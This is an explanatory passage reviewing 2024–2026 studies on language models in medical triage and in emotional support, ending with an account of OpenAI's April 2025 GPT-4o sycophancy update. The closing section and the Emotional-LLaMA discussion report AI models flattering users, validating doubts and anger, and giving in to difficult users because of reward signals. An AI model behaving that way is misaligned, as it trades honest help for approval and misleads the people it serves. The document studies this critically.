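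Few shopkeepers would have known about that law, but most would have asked why a snack shop should bet on the price of onions, especially at a price that left it no expected profit. Cash's own rules required a margin of at least 50%.

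## Medical advice: exam questions, real patients and emergencies

A question in a medical licensing exam is a structured task. It describes the patient in a paragraph, includes the relevant facts and has one agreed answer. Language models now get nearly all such questions right. But someone at home with a bad headache has to work out which facts to mention, and they want to know whether to take a painkiller, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Doctors call this decision triage, and it takes judgement when the signs conflict.

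In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published two studies of how well language models help the public with triage. Both found serious failures, though the causes were largely different.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain each case, and any condition on their lists counted as relevant.

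In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The team randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

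The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group was better at naming a relevant condition, with odds of doing so 1.76 times those of the people using a model. If a third of the people using a model named one (odds of 1 to 2), about 47% of the control group would have. All the groups were about equally good at choosing the level of care, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

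GPT-4o's users were nevertheless more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. A company relying on such ratings, as Klarna relied on satisfaction scores, would not have noticed that its users were doing worse.

### Where the right answer got lost

The team kept the conversations, so it could see roughly where correct answers were lost. For every 100 cases, the models named a relevant condition about 95 times when working alone and about 69 times in conversation with a participant. The participants' final answers included one at most 34 times. About 26 correct answers were therefore lost before a model mentioned the condition, and about 35 more were lost afterwards.

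| Model | Names a relevant condition from the full scenario | Mentions one in conversation | Chooses the right care from the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions when given the full scenario and the best in conversation, though the differences in conversation are within the margin of error. These results give no reason to think that the model with the most medical knowledge is also the best adviser.

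Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them. The model could have asked for the missing details, and noticing the need to ask is part of knowing the limits of your competence.

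Two participants described the student's headache to GPT-4o. Both mentioned terrible pain, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The team presents this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly. A sudden onset is an important sign of bleeding around the brain, the condition in this scenario. GPT-4o advised the first participant without asking how the headache had started. A doctor on the phone would probably have asked, and would have worried about the stiff neck in any case.

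Even when a model mentioned the right condition, participants often found it hard to pick out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Some had limited the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms. One person said they followed the advice because the AI "seemed pretty confident".

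The models also made mistakes that the participants did not cause. In one conversation, a model told someone in the UK to call part of a US phone number and then Australia's emergency number. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the wrong level of care in almost 44% of cases. They were much better at identifying possible illnesses than at determining how soon the patient needed care.

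### Why exams and simulated patients gave no warning

To see whether exam scores would have predicted these results, the team gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of 60%. But in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. In an exam question, the writer has already chosen which details the patient should mention, and nobody has to understand the answer and act on it.

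The team also tested simulated patients, which seem closer to real use. GPT-4o played the patient, with instructions to use plain language, invent no symptoms and consult one of the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human participants. They also behaved far more uniformly, choosing the right care in either all ten attempts or none in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario didn't predict how well people would do in it.

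This matters for training as well as testing. A laboratory could easily train a model in conversations with simulated patients and grade it against the doctors' answers, which would meet most of Wei's conditions for a verifiable task. But if simulated patients describe their symptoms more completely than real patients do, the model could score higher without helping real patients much.

The trial took place between August and October 2024, so its models are now old. The participants weren't ill. They earned £2.25 for imagining symptoms from a written description, and someone in real pain might take more care over what they tell the model, or might be too frightened to describe their symptoms well. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. Models can't improve much at naming conditions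 from a full description, since the old ones already managed 94.9%. Most of the gain would have to come from models asking better questions and explaining their answers more clearly.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52%

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began the tests reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The team used 60 vignettes (short descriptions of a patient) covering 30 situations, each written once with test results and examination findings and once without. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether somebody had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This made 16 variants of each vignette and gave 960 responses.

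ChatGPT Health had to reply with a short explanation, a confidence level and one of four letters. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. The prompt required it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians had used published guidelines to decide on the right letter, or on two acceptable letters for borderline cases.

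Among the cases with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health did well on the middle levels of urgency, getting 93% of B cases and 77% of C cases right. It overestimated the urgency of 65% of the cases that could be managed at home and underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies.

In its explanations, ChatGPT Health sometimes identified the danger and then played it down. One patient was a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health pointed out that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of inadequate breathing, but it usually chose C after noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In another case, it correctly identified early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, but sometimes recommended seeing a doctor within two days. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues,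 even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency.

The asthma mistake looks like a failure of judgement, because ChatGPT Health weighed a worrying sign against reassuring ones and reached a different conclusion from the physicians. The ketoacidosis case, however, required only a simple rule, which ChatGPT Health either hadn't learned or didn't apply.

The stated confidence was little help in spotting such mistakes, averaging 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. Among responses to the same vignette, confidence had no clear relationship with accuracy.

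The 52% comes from 33 errors in 64 responses, which covered only two illnesses, asthma (28 errors) and ketoacidosis (5). One of the journal's reviewers objected that the test was much smaller than 960 responses suggest, because most of the variations hardly affected the answers. After the reviewers pointed out the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta). ChatGPT Health got all 128 of the added responses right. Across all six illnesses, it underrated the urgency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%.

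Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. This is plausible, but two illnesses are weak evidence for it. The researchers ran the additional test more than two weeks after the main one, so OpenAI may have changed the system in between.

The team also checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed its suicide-crisis alert when it should. The alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses to people who had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 responses to people who didn't. Its absence from five in six responses to people with a method in mind is a serious failure. In one scenario, the alert appeared every time when the message contained no laboratory results and never when the message included them. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the senior author, Girish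 Nadkarni, calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", but "erratic" fits the study's counts better.

OpenAI told Pulse, a publication for health professionals, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. A group in Sydney tested how much this difference matters.

### The same patients, four ways of asking

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic version of each of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. One was the original prompt, and another kept the original wording but let the model answer freely. For the other two, they rewrote each case as a patient might put it, without changing the facts, and asked for either a free answer or a single letter. Two language models converted the free answers into letters.

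Accuracy across all 60 vignettes varied little with the format, staying between 78.7% and 84.4%. ChatGPT Health had scored 80% on the same versions. The format mattered much more for the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how often the models recommended the emergency department for these.

| Emergency | Original prompt | Original wording, free answer | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
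|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Rated too low, all four | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

(The counts for free answers use the verdicts of one of the two converting models. The bottom row combines both.)

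The free-text answers on ketoacidosis explain much of the difference. When the patient reported only symptoms, the models typically wrote that it looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The models that converted these answers to letters were told to score the main recommendation, so most answers became a C. When the answering models had to give one letter themselves, they chose D every time. A physician who reviewed a sample without knowing the scores thought the free-text advice was safe.

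In other cases, forcing a choice caused the errors. In an earlier experiment, the group wrote its own asthma case and gave it to five models, 25 times each with free answers and 25 times each as multiple choice. All five recommended emergency care every time when they could answer freely. When they had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never, while the two Claude models chose it every time. The group originally concluded that natural conversation corrects the models' triage errors, but withdrew that as a general claim after the larger study's results suggested the opposite.

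The right answer for the asthma patient is also in dispute. The models usually rated the version without test results below D in every format. The physician who checked the answers in Sydney did not agree that D was the only defensible choice for someone who could still speak in full sentences. Three physicians at Mount Sinai had decided that it was, with support from American and British guidelines, and one physician's disagreement doesn't prove them wrong. But this patient accounts for 28 of the 33 errors in the headline result. Without this case, ChatGPT Health would have underrated 5 of 32 emergencies, or 16%.

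Despite the reply, some of the criticism of ChatGPT Health still holds. It underrated the urgency of the condition of the asthma patient with test results in 13 of 16 responses, including the one to the basic version. The six models in Sydney were given the same prompt and sent that patient to the emergency department in all 12 attempts, so the format can't explain the difference. Mount Sinai's records list a small model, GPT-5 mini, behind ChatGPT Health at the time, so the product may have been weaker on this case.

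Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in Australia. They also collected a new response for each format, so the models' advice may have changed along with the scoring. Their results show that the measured failure rate depends on the format, but not how much of it is due to the format alone.

They also found that none of the four formats resembles a real consultation. About 60% of the free answers to the patient-style messages made the decision to seek emergency care depend on something the model didn't know yet, and 37% asked the patient a question. In ordinary use, the patient would reply and the advice might change, but the test scored the model's first reply as its final decision.

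### Fifteen chatbots and 23 missed emergencies

Psychiatric emergencies are a harder test of judgement in one respect, because often no blood test or blood pressure reading can settle how urgent a case is. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested models from eight companies on 112 invented cases, ranging from routine problems to emergencies that needed immediate assessment. For each case, the chatbot received one message, typically of more than 500 words, with all the facts it needed.

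The chatbots underrated 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, and recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours in all 23. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the chatbots all saw the same small set of cases. When the team used 50 clinicians' ratings as the standard instead of its own labels, the rate was 8.1%.

The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers recommended more urgent care than the case needed. The chatbots did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week. They got only 19.6% of these right, fewer than random guessing would. Clinicians also disagreed more about the intermediate levels of urgency, so some of these errors may reflect ambiguous cases. But the chatbots still did worst at this level when the team counted only the cases on which most clinicians agreed.

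These results differ greatly from the 52% for ChatGPT Health, but the explanations for the missed emergencies are similar. The chatbots often recognised that a person had deteriorated badly or could no longer keep themselves safe, but chose the less urgent level because the person wasn't actively suicidal or violent. ChatGPT Health gave much the same reasoning for the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences. In both studies, a model identified the danger but discounted it because a textbook sign was missing. Since the two teams worked separately and used different illnesses, this shared pattern is better evidence of a real weakness than either result alone.

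The test's format probably doesn't explain these results. The team repeated the test without the definitions of the four levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation. The chatbots recognised 96.2% of the emergencies, slightly more than before, and most of their errors were still on the side of caution.

Each chatbot also had to state its confidence. Of the 1,665 ratings available, 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A rule that handed over every case without a high rating would have sent about 73 cases to a clinician and caught none of the missed emergencies. The chatbots gave no useful signal of where their competence ended. (Whether models decline medical questions they can't answer is a separate problem, which belongs with other unanswerable questions.)

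The chatbots were better at ranking the cases by urgency. They put the cases in a similar order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. When Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted those lines for each chatbot, accuracy improved on reworded versions of the same cases, and the chatbots missed no more emergencies than before. As with the refund threshold, the right place for the line depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A missed emergency can be fatal, so some excess caution is sensible, although it sends people to emergency departments unnecessarily.

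The team compared an older and a newer chatbot from each of four model families. The newer one recognised more emergencies in two families, the same number in one and fewer in the other.

Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells its own health assistant and paid for the clinicians' ratings. The test did not include any of Microsoft's chatbots. Language models wrote the cases and the messages, and the Oxford trial gives good reason to doubt that such messages resemble what people would type.

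### Trials with real patients

Sumant Ranji, a physician who directs a programme on diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, commented on both *Nature Medicine* studies in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. He argues that the decisive test is real-world triage, where he thinks clinicians still have the advantage. Two studies from 2026 come closer to such a test, though neither measures missed emergencies in ordinary use.

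*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, a medical system from Google, with 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at an academic medical centre. Each patient described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before the visit. Supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. The patients were highly satisfied and thought better of AI afterwards.

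This is encouraging, but the study had no control group, and all the patients were due to see a clinician anyway. A hundred patients are also too few to rule out rare dangers. Even if 3% of conversations were unsafe enough to stop, a study of 100 would have about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none.

Google also tested an agent that helps people prepare for an appointment. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomised 802 people in the US. Afterwards, 73.8% of the agent's users said they felt prepared, 16.8 percentage points more than in the control group. Clinicians who didn't know which system had produced a conversation also rated the agent higher.

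But the clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' own reports, so the conversations that clinicians rated highest were not reliably the ones that helped patients feel prepared. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture different things. If so, each is an incomplete measure of good advice, and training a model on only one might not improve the other. Only 460 of the 802 participants answered the survey, which measured how prepared they felt for an appointment, not whether they received better care.

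### What a better model could fix

The failures that are most clearly the models' own occurred when they had all the facts. These include the wrong levels of care that the 2024 models chose from the full scenarios, ChatGPT Health's usual answer to the asthma patient with test results (if D is the right answer), most of the missed psychiatric emergencies, and the uninformative confidence ratings.

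Some of these failures may be easy to reduce. The Sydney group added an instruction to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition is and how soon someone must see the patient. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant got 90.0% of the vignettes right and GPT-5.4 got 88.3%, the two highest scores in the study. The group ran this test only once, but the result suggests that the models have some relevant knowledge that their answers don't always reflect.

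Better medical knowledge in the model would do little for the Oxford participants, because most of the failures occurred in their conversations with it. Participants left out symptoms, the model didn't prompt for missing details, or its output listed the right condition among several without indicating which mattered. It would be unfair to blame the patients, since drawing out the facts and giving clear advice are part of a doctor's job. A company that offers medical advice to the public takes on the same responsibility, even if its model scores well on exams.

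The 52% figure depends a good deal on which emergencies the team counted, a disputed label and a rule against asking questions. Changing the format could raise or lower other models' failure rates on the same cases, so no single figure from such a test reliably estimates how often people get dangerous advice.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is a conversation in which the patient's answers are fixed in advance. Each model could then ask any question, and all would get the same facts in reply. The student's headache would be a good first case, because the scripted patient could mention the sudden onset only when the model asked how the pain began.

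## Emotional support: how readers rate it and what the ratings leave out

Doctors can usually agree on which patients need an ambulance, but they would find it harder to agree on what to write to a woman who tells a chatbot that her sister has stopped speaking to her. She wants understanding at least as much as advice, and many people assume a machine can't offer understanding.

### Four things people call empathy

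Suppose the woman writes to a friend instead. He may realise that she is more ashamed than angry, feel some of her distress himself, and care enough to drive over the next morning. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) uses psychologists' terms for these responses. Cognitive empathy is recognising a feeling, affective empathy is sharing it, and motivational empathy is caring about the person and being willing to make an effort for them. If the friend's reply shows her his understanding and care, that is expressed empathy.

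A person can recognise feelings, share them, or care about the people who have them without doing the other two. A confidence trickster is often very good at recognising the feelings of people he doesn't care about. An experienced nurse may care a great deal about her patients without sharing each one's distress.

Most studies comparing AI with people measure only expressed empathy, so they can't show that anyone cares.

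### What fifteen studies found

The evidence on expressed empathy mostly contradicts the common claim that AI systems do less well at it. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, collected 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbots with doctors, nurses and other health staff. Both replied to messages from real patients or from people asking health questions online. In 13 of the studies, raters found the chatbot's replies significantly more empathic. In the other two, both in dermatology, raters favoured the human replies.

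Howcroft and colleagues could combine the results of 13 studies (not quite the same 13), all of which used ChatGPT. The studies used different rating scales, so the team converted each result into a standardised mean difference:

$$d = \frac{\text{average AI rating} - \text{average human rating}}{\text{standard deviation of the ratings}}$$

The combined difference was 0.87 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. This is roughly two points on a ten-point scale. For example, if human replies averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 2.3, the chatbot's replies would average 7. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 73% of the time, and lower about 27% of the time. The 73% is Φ(0.87/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

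The average hides large differences between the studies. Howcroft and colleagues estimate that 97% of the variation between results reflects real differences and not chance. Some examples show the range:

| Messages | Who wrote the human replies | Difference in favour of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' complaints | Patient relations officers | 2.08 |
| Health questions on social media | Physicians | 1.91 |
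| Mental health questions on social media | Licensed mental health professionals | 0.97 |
| Messages to an internal medicine clinic | Physicians, nurses and front-line staff | 0.48 |
| Emails about multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | 0.15 |
| Messages to dermatologists | Dermatologists | −0.99 |

Some of the largest differences come from studies that used doctors' replies to strangers on the internet. A doctor answering a stranger's question for free may type only two lines, so these studies may compare the chatbot with replies well below what doctors could write. Only two of the 15 studies, the internal medicine and dermatology studies in the table, used professionals' replies to their own patients, written with access to the patients' records. Both results are below the average.

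The measurements were also crude. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, often a single rating, such as how empathic a reply was on a scale from 1 to 5. Only a study on multiple sclerosis used an established questionnaire, and it found the smallest advantage for AI. It used only four emails, though, so the questionnaire may not be why the advantage was smaller.

In every study, the raters were observers such as clinicians, students or people standing in for patients, so we don't know how the people who wrote the messages would have rated the replies. The raters judged only text, so doctors got no credit for tone of voice or body language. The chatbots were mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

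Four more recent experiments had similar results. In the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*, people rated ChatGPT's written responses to good and bad events as more compassionate than those of ordinary people and of trained crisis responders. Dariya Ovsyannikova, who led the study and has volunteered on a crisis line, points out that AI doesn't get tired.

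In *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026), 431 people read messages of verbal harassment and supportive replies to them. GPT-4o's replies scored 5.25 on average for validating the reader's emotions, compared with 4.38 for laypeople's and 4.07 for mental health professionals'. Oddly, the professionals did no better than the laypeople. A short written reply to a stranger probably makes little use of their training, much of which is in asking questions and listening over several meetings. So the result doesn't show that GPT-4o is better than a therapist.

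Language models mostly suggested active coping strategies, such as confronting or reporting the harasser, while the professionals slightly more often suggested ignoring or blocking them. Readers felt better able to cope after reading the models' replies. But nobody in the study acted on the advice, and blocking an abuser is sometimes wiser.

### A well-liked template

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) examined the text of these replies to find out why readers like them so much. They defined ten tactics that a supportive message can use, such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling, giving advice, asking a question or mentioning a similar experience. They then marked where each tactic appeared in thousands of replies to people seeking support on the discussion site Reddit.

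A typical reply to the woman about her sister might be: "I'm so sorry you're going through this. It sounds as if your sister's silence has left you feeling shut out. Anyone would find that painful. You could write her a short letter. Many families find that a letter feels less confrontational than a call." These sentences, in order, express an emotion, paraphrase, validate, advise and inform. If each tactic is coded as a letter, the reply becomes the string XPVAI, and a computer can search thousands of these strings for common patterns.

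The team found a template that fits most AI replies. It starts with an optional expression of emotion, then any mixture of paraphrasing and validation. Advice and information follow, tied back to the person's situation and sometimes interrupted by more reassurance. The template fitted between 83% and 90% of the replies from three models, but 40% of those from hired people with a psychology background.

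The researchers had found the template in those same replies, so they tested it again on 1,000 new posts with newer versions of the models. It fitted 60% to 83% of the AI replies and 6.4% of the human ones. The human figure fell so far partly because the new human replies were popular Reddit comments, 68% of which included the writer's own experience, compared with 17% of the hired writers' earlier replies.

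In the first set, the models never claimed an experience of their own, as honesty requires. They asked questions in at most about 11% of their replies. This could be a serious omission for the woman with the silent sister, because good advice depends on what happened before the silence. But each model wrote only one message, so it would never have seen her answer.

Gueorguieva and colleagues mean "template" as a description, not a criticism. The models may have learned a pattern that works, and the hired writers used it fairly often too. Someone who reads one of these replies has no reason to find it formulaic, but after ten she may notice that the reply about her bad day at work followed the same template as the one about her dog's death.

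Newer models also sound alike. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other models comfort a person in a simulated conversation. They scored how much each message differed in meaning from another supporter's, with 0 for no difference. The models averaged about 0.2 and people chosen at random about 0.44. The best tenth of the human supporters scored between 0.35 and 0.38, so they sounded somewhat more alike than the randomly chosen people but much less alike than the models.

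### People who felt empathy and didn't show it

In their main experiment, Kumar and colleagues asked 968 US adults to comfort a language model that played someone in trouble, for example after losing a job or a family member. Each participant had three four-minute conversations. Another language model then scored how well participants encouraged the character to say more, validated feelings and showed understanding. It took off points when they gave unsolicited advice, turned the conversation to themselves or dismissed feelings.

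Participants' scores were almost unrelated to how empathic they said they were. Their answers to two empathy questionnaires explained at most 0.4% of the variation in scores. After the conversations, 87% of participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the scoring model agreed in only 9% of cases.

Some participants did a little practice, with feedback from an AI coach after each conversation, and their scores rose by about one standard deviation. In a separate test with 150 people, raters usually preferred the conversations that the scoring model had rated higher, so the improvement probably wasn't just a quirk of the model.

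The participants knew they were role-playing, and it may be hard to comfort a language model sincerely. Four minutes of typing also leaves out most of what friends do for each other. Even so, the experiment suggests that expressing empathy is partly a technique, which people can learn without coming to feel more of it. The warmth or bluntness of an email is therefore poor evidence of whether the doctor or model that wrote it cares.

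This also helps explain why the verifiability thesis seems to fail here. There is no correct answer to check a comforting reply against, but readers agree fairly often about which of two replies is better, and a reward model can learn from their judgements. So expressed empathy in a short text may be easier to train than many people assume.

Raters and experts don't always want the same thing, though. Kumar and colleagues treat unsolicited advice as a fault because it can make people feel that nobody is listening. The popular AI template nearly always includes advice, at least in the first set of replies, where 89% to 99% contained some. Many of the people on Reddit may have wanted advice, and the woman may too, but a supporter would have to ask her to find out.

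### When the other person pushes back

Writing a single kind reply is an easy test of emotional support. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark from the company Hippocratic AI and three universities, uses 300 conversations between someone seeking support and a supporter. People and 16 language models each wrote the supporter's next message, and raters chose between pairs without knowing who had written them. Across all comparisons between a person and a model, raters preferred the model's message 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and the rest were ties.

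Excluding ties, the models in HEART won about 57% of the time, compared with 73% in the meta-analysis, although HEART's models were mostly newer. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because HEART included some weak models and used different human writers.

In 20 of the conversations, the person seeking support was angry, sceptical or resistant to help. In these, the leading models did only about as well as the average person. People more often named the tension openly or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance that had worked in other conversations. Twenty conversations are too few for a firm conclusion, and HEART calls this part exploratory.

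Models with greater general ability also tend to score higher on emotional support. HEART found a correlation of 0.70 between its scores and an index of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, whereas we would expect a weak correlation if AI were good at structured tasks and bad at everything else. There are large exceptions, however. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the same score on the general index, but o3 led by about 116 points on HEART's Elo-style scale. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about two comparisons out of three.

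Model judges agreed with human raters 78.7% of the time, almost as often as the raters agreed with each other (79.5%). In the cases that divided people, agreement with the models fell to 61.3%, and the models more often favoured warm messages that could have been sent to anyone. A laboratory that used such a judge to provide the reward would be training its model towards that kind of message. HEART also has a conflict of interest, because Hippocratic AI's own model came second on its leaderboard.

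HEART's conversations stop after one new message. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated longer ones, in which a language model played users with something on their conscience. One user had broken a vase in a shop and insisted that it didn't matter because shops are rich. In half of the conversations, the simulated user followed a script in which they hesitated, got angry, challenged the assistant and finally gave up.

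Another model checked each conversation for failures. GPT-4o failed at least once in 64% of the conversations without the script and in 77% of those with it. Sometimes an assistant repeated the same refusal word for word, or said it was sorry to hear about the user's struggles and then immediately lectured them about stealing. Sometimes it gave in, for example by agreeing that the vase might not matter much and then adding a weak reminder to act responsibly.

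These percentages count every conversation that contained even one poor reply. Human coders accepted 92% of a sample of the labels, though their agreement with each other was weak after correcting for chance. Nobody tested how often a person would have failed with the same difficult users. GPT-4o was the strongest of the five models, and all five are old.

The study compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Emotional-LLaMA, a version given extra training in emotional support. When GPT-4o judged the conversations, Emotional-LLaMA scored higher for empathy (6.81 against 6.47 out of 10) and lower for ethical guidance (6.38 against 6.58). When Gemini 2.5 judged them, the gain in empathy almost disappeared and the loss in ethical guidance grew to half a point. The extra training seems to have made the model slightly worse at telling people what they didn't want to hear.

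### The same words with a different label

Most of these ratings are blind, so the raters don't know whether a person or a machine wrote a reply. This is good practice because it stops raters from marking down a reply just because a machine wrote it. But people who use a chatbot normally know what it is, so blind ratings leave out the effect of knowing, which matters in real use.

Researchers can measure how knowing the source affects ratings by showing two groups the same text and telling only one of them that an AI wrote it. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite three studies in which readers gave lower empathy ratings to text labelled as AI-written, whoever had written it. In the Toronto experiments, participants' preference for the AI responses also shifted once they knew the source. Howcroft and colleagues describe a similar result from online support chats, where users rated AI-assisted replies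 as more empathic than human ones until they learned that AI had been involved.

This could be a prejudice. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who worked on the Toronto study, expects it to fade as people get used to AI, especially among the young.

But it can also be reasonable to value the same words less after learning that an AI wrote them. Suppose the woman is very moved by a long, thoughtful message from her cousin, and a week later he mentions that ChatGPT wrote it. She had taken the message as a sign that he had spent an evening thinking about her, and now she knows he hadn't. More experience with AI might make her care about this less, or it might make her suspicious of every long message she gets.

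The label therefore makes the 0.87 matter less in practice, because a clinic that tells its patients about the chatbot, as it should, can't expect the full difference. But for someone awake at midnight with nobody to call, a reply she values less than a friend's may still be better than no reply.

### Does it matter that nobody feels anything?

Some scholars think the ratings don't measure true empathy. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2022) and Perry (2023) for the argument that AI can't truly empathise because it has no emotions. If empathy means sharing a feeling or wanting to help, text alone isn't empathy, however good it sounds. We have no agreed test for whether an AI system feels anything, but the argument rests only on the common view that today's systems don't.

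A related argument is that support means more when the person giving it has something at stake. The friend who drives over in the morning gives up his Saturday. His attention is limited, so giving it to her means something. A chatbot can answer a million people at once without giving up anything.

The usual reply is that the person in distress matters more than what the helper feels. The Toronto team points out that some human carers have to hold back their empathy to avoid burning out. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing as she says the right thing, yet still comfort her patient. If a chatbot's reply helps the woman sleep and call her sister the next day, she may not much care whether we call it empathy. Some evidence of benefit goes beyond ratings. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a clinical trial which suggested that a therapy chatbot can reduce symptoms of depression,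 anxiety and eating disorders.

The two sides disagree partly about a definition, which no experiment will settle, and partly about where the benefit comes from, which researchers can study. A chatbot can provide much of what people need if the benefit comes mostly from the words themselves. But if people are comforted mainly by knowing that somebody cares, a chatbot can comfort them only by misleading them. The label experiments suggest that both matter, but they measure reactions to a text, so they don't show how much each contributes to how someone feels a month later.

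Caring also affects what a supporter does. A friend who cares about the woman will ask next week how things went, and he may tell her that she was unfair to her sister, even if she doesn't thank him for it. A system might be built to do the same without feeling anything, but it is unlikely to learn this if its training rewards replies that please her right away.

### The update that agreed with everyone

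OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, is an example of this problem. Soon after its release on 25 April 2025, users complained that the model had become absurdly flattering. This is known as sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the pursuit of human approval above everything else. According to OpenAI's own description, which the blogger lennxa reposted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

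OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A post of the same name on the company's community forum, dated 29 April 2025, quotes its conclusion that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI then published a longer account, *Expanding on sycophancy*. The update had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI considered this signal useful in itself, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company also said that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

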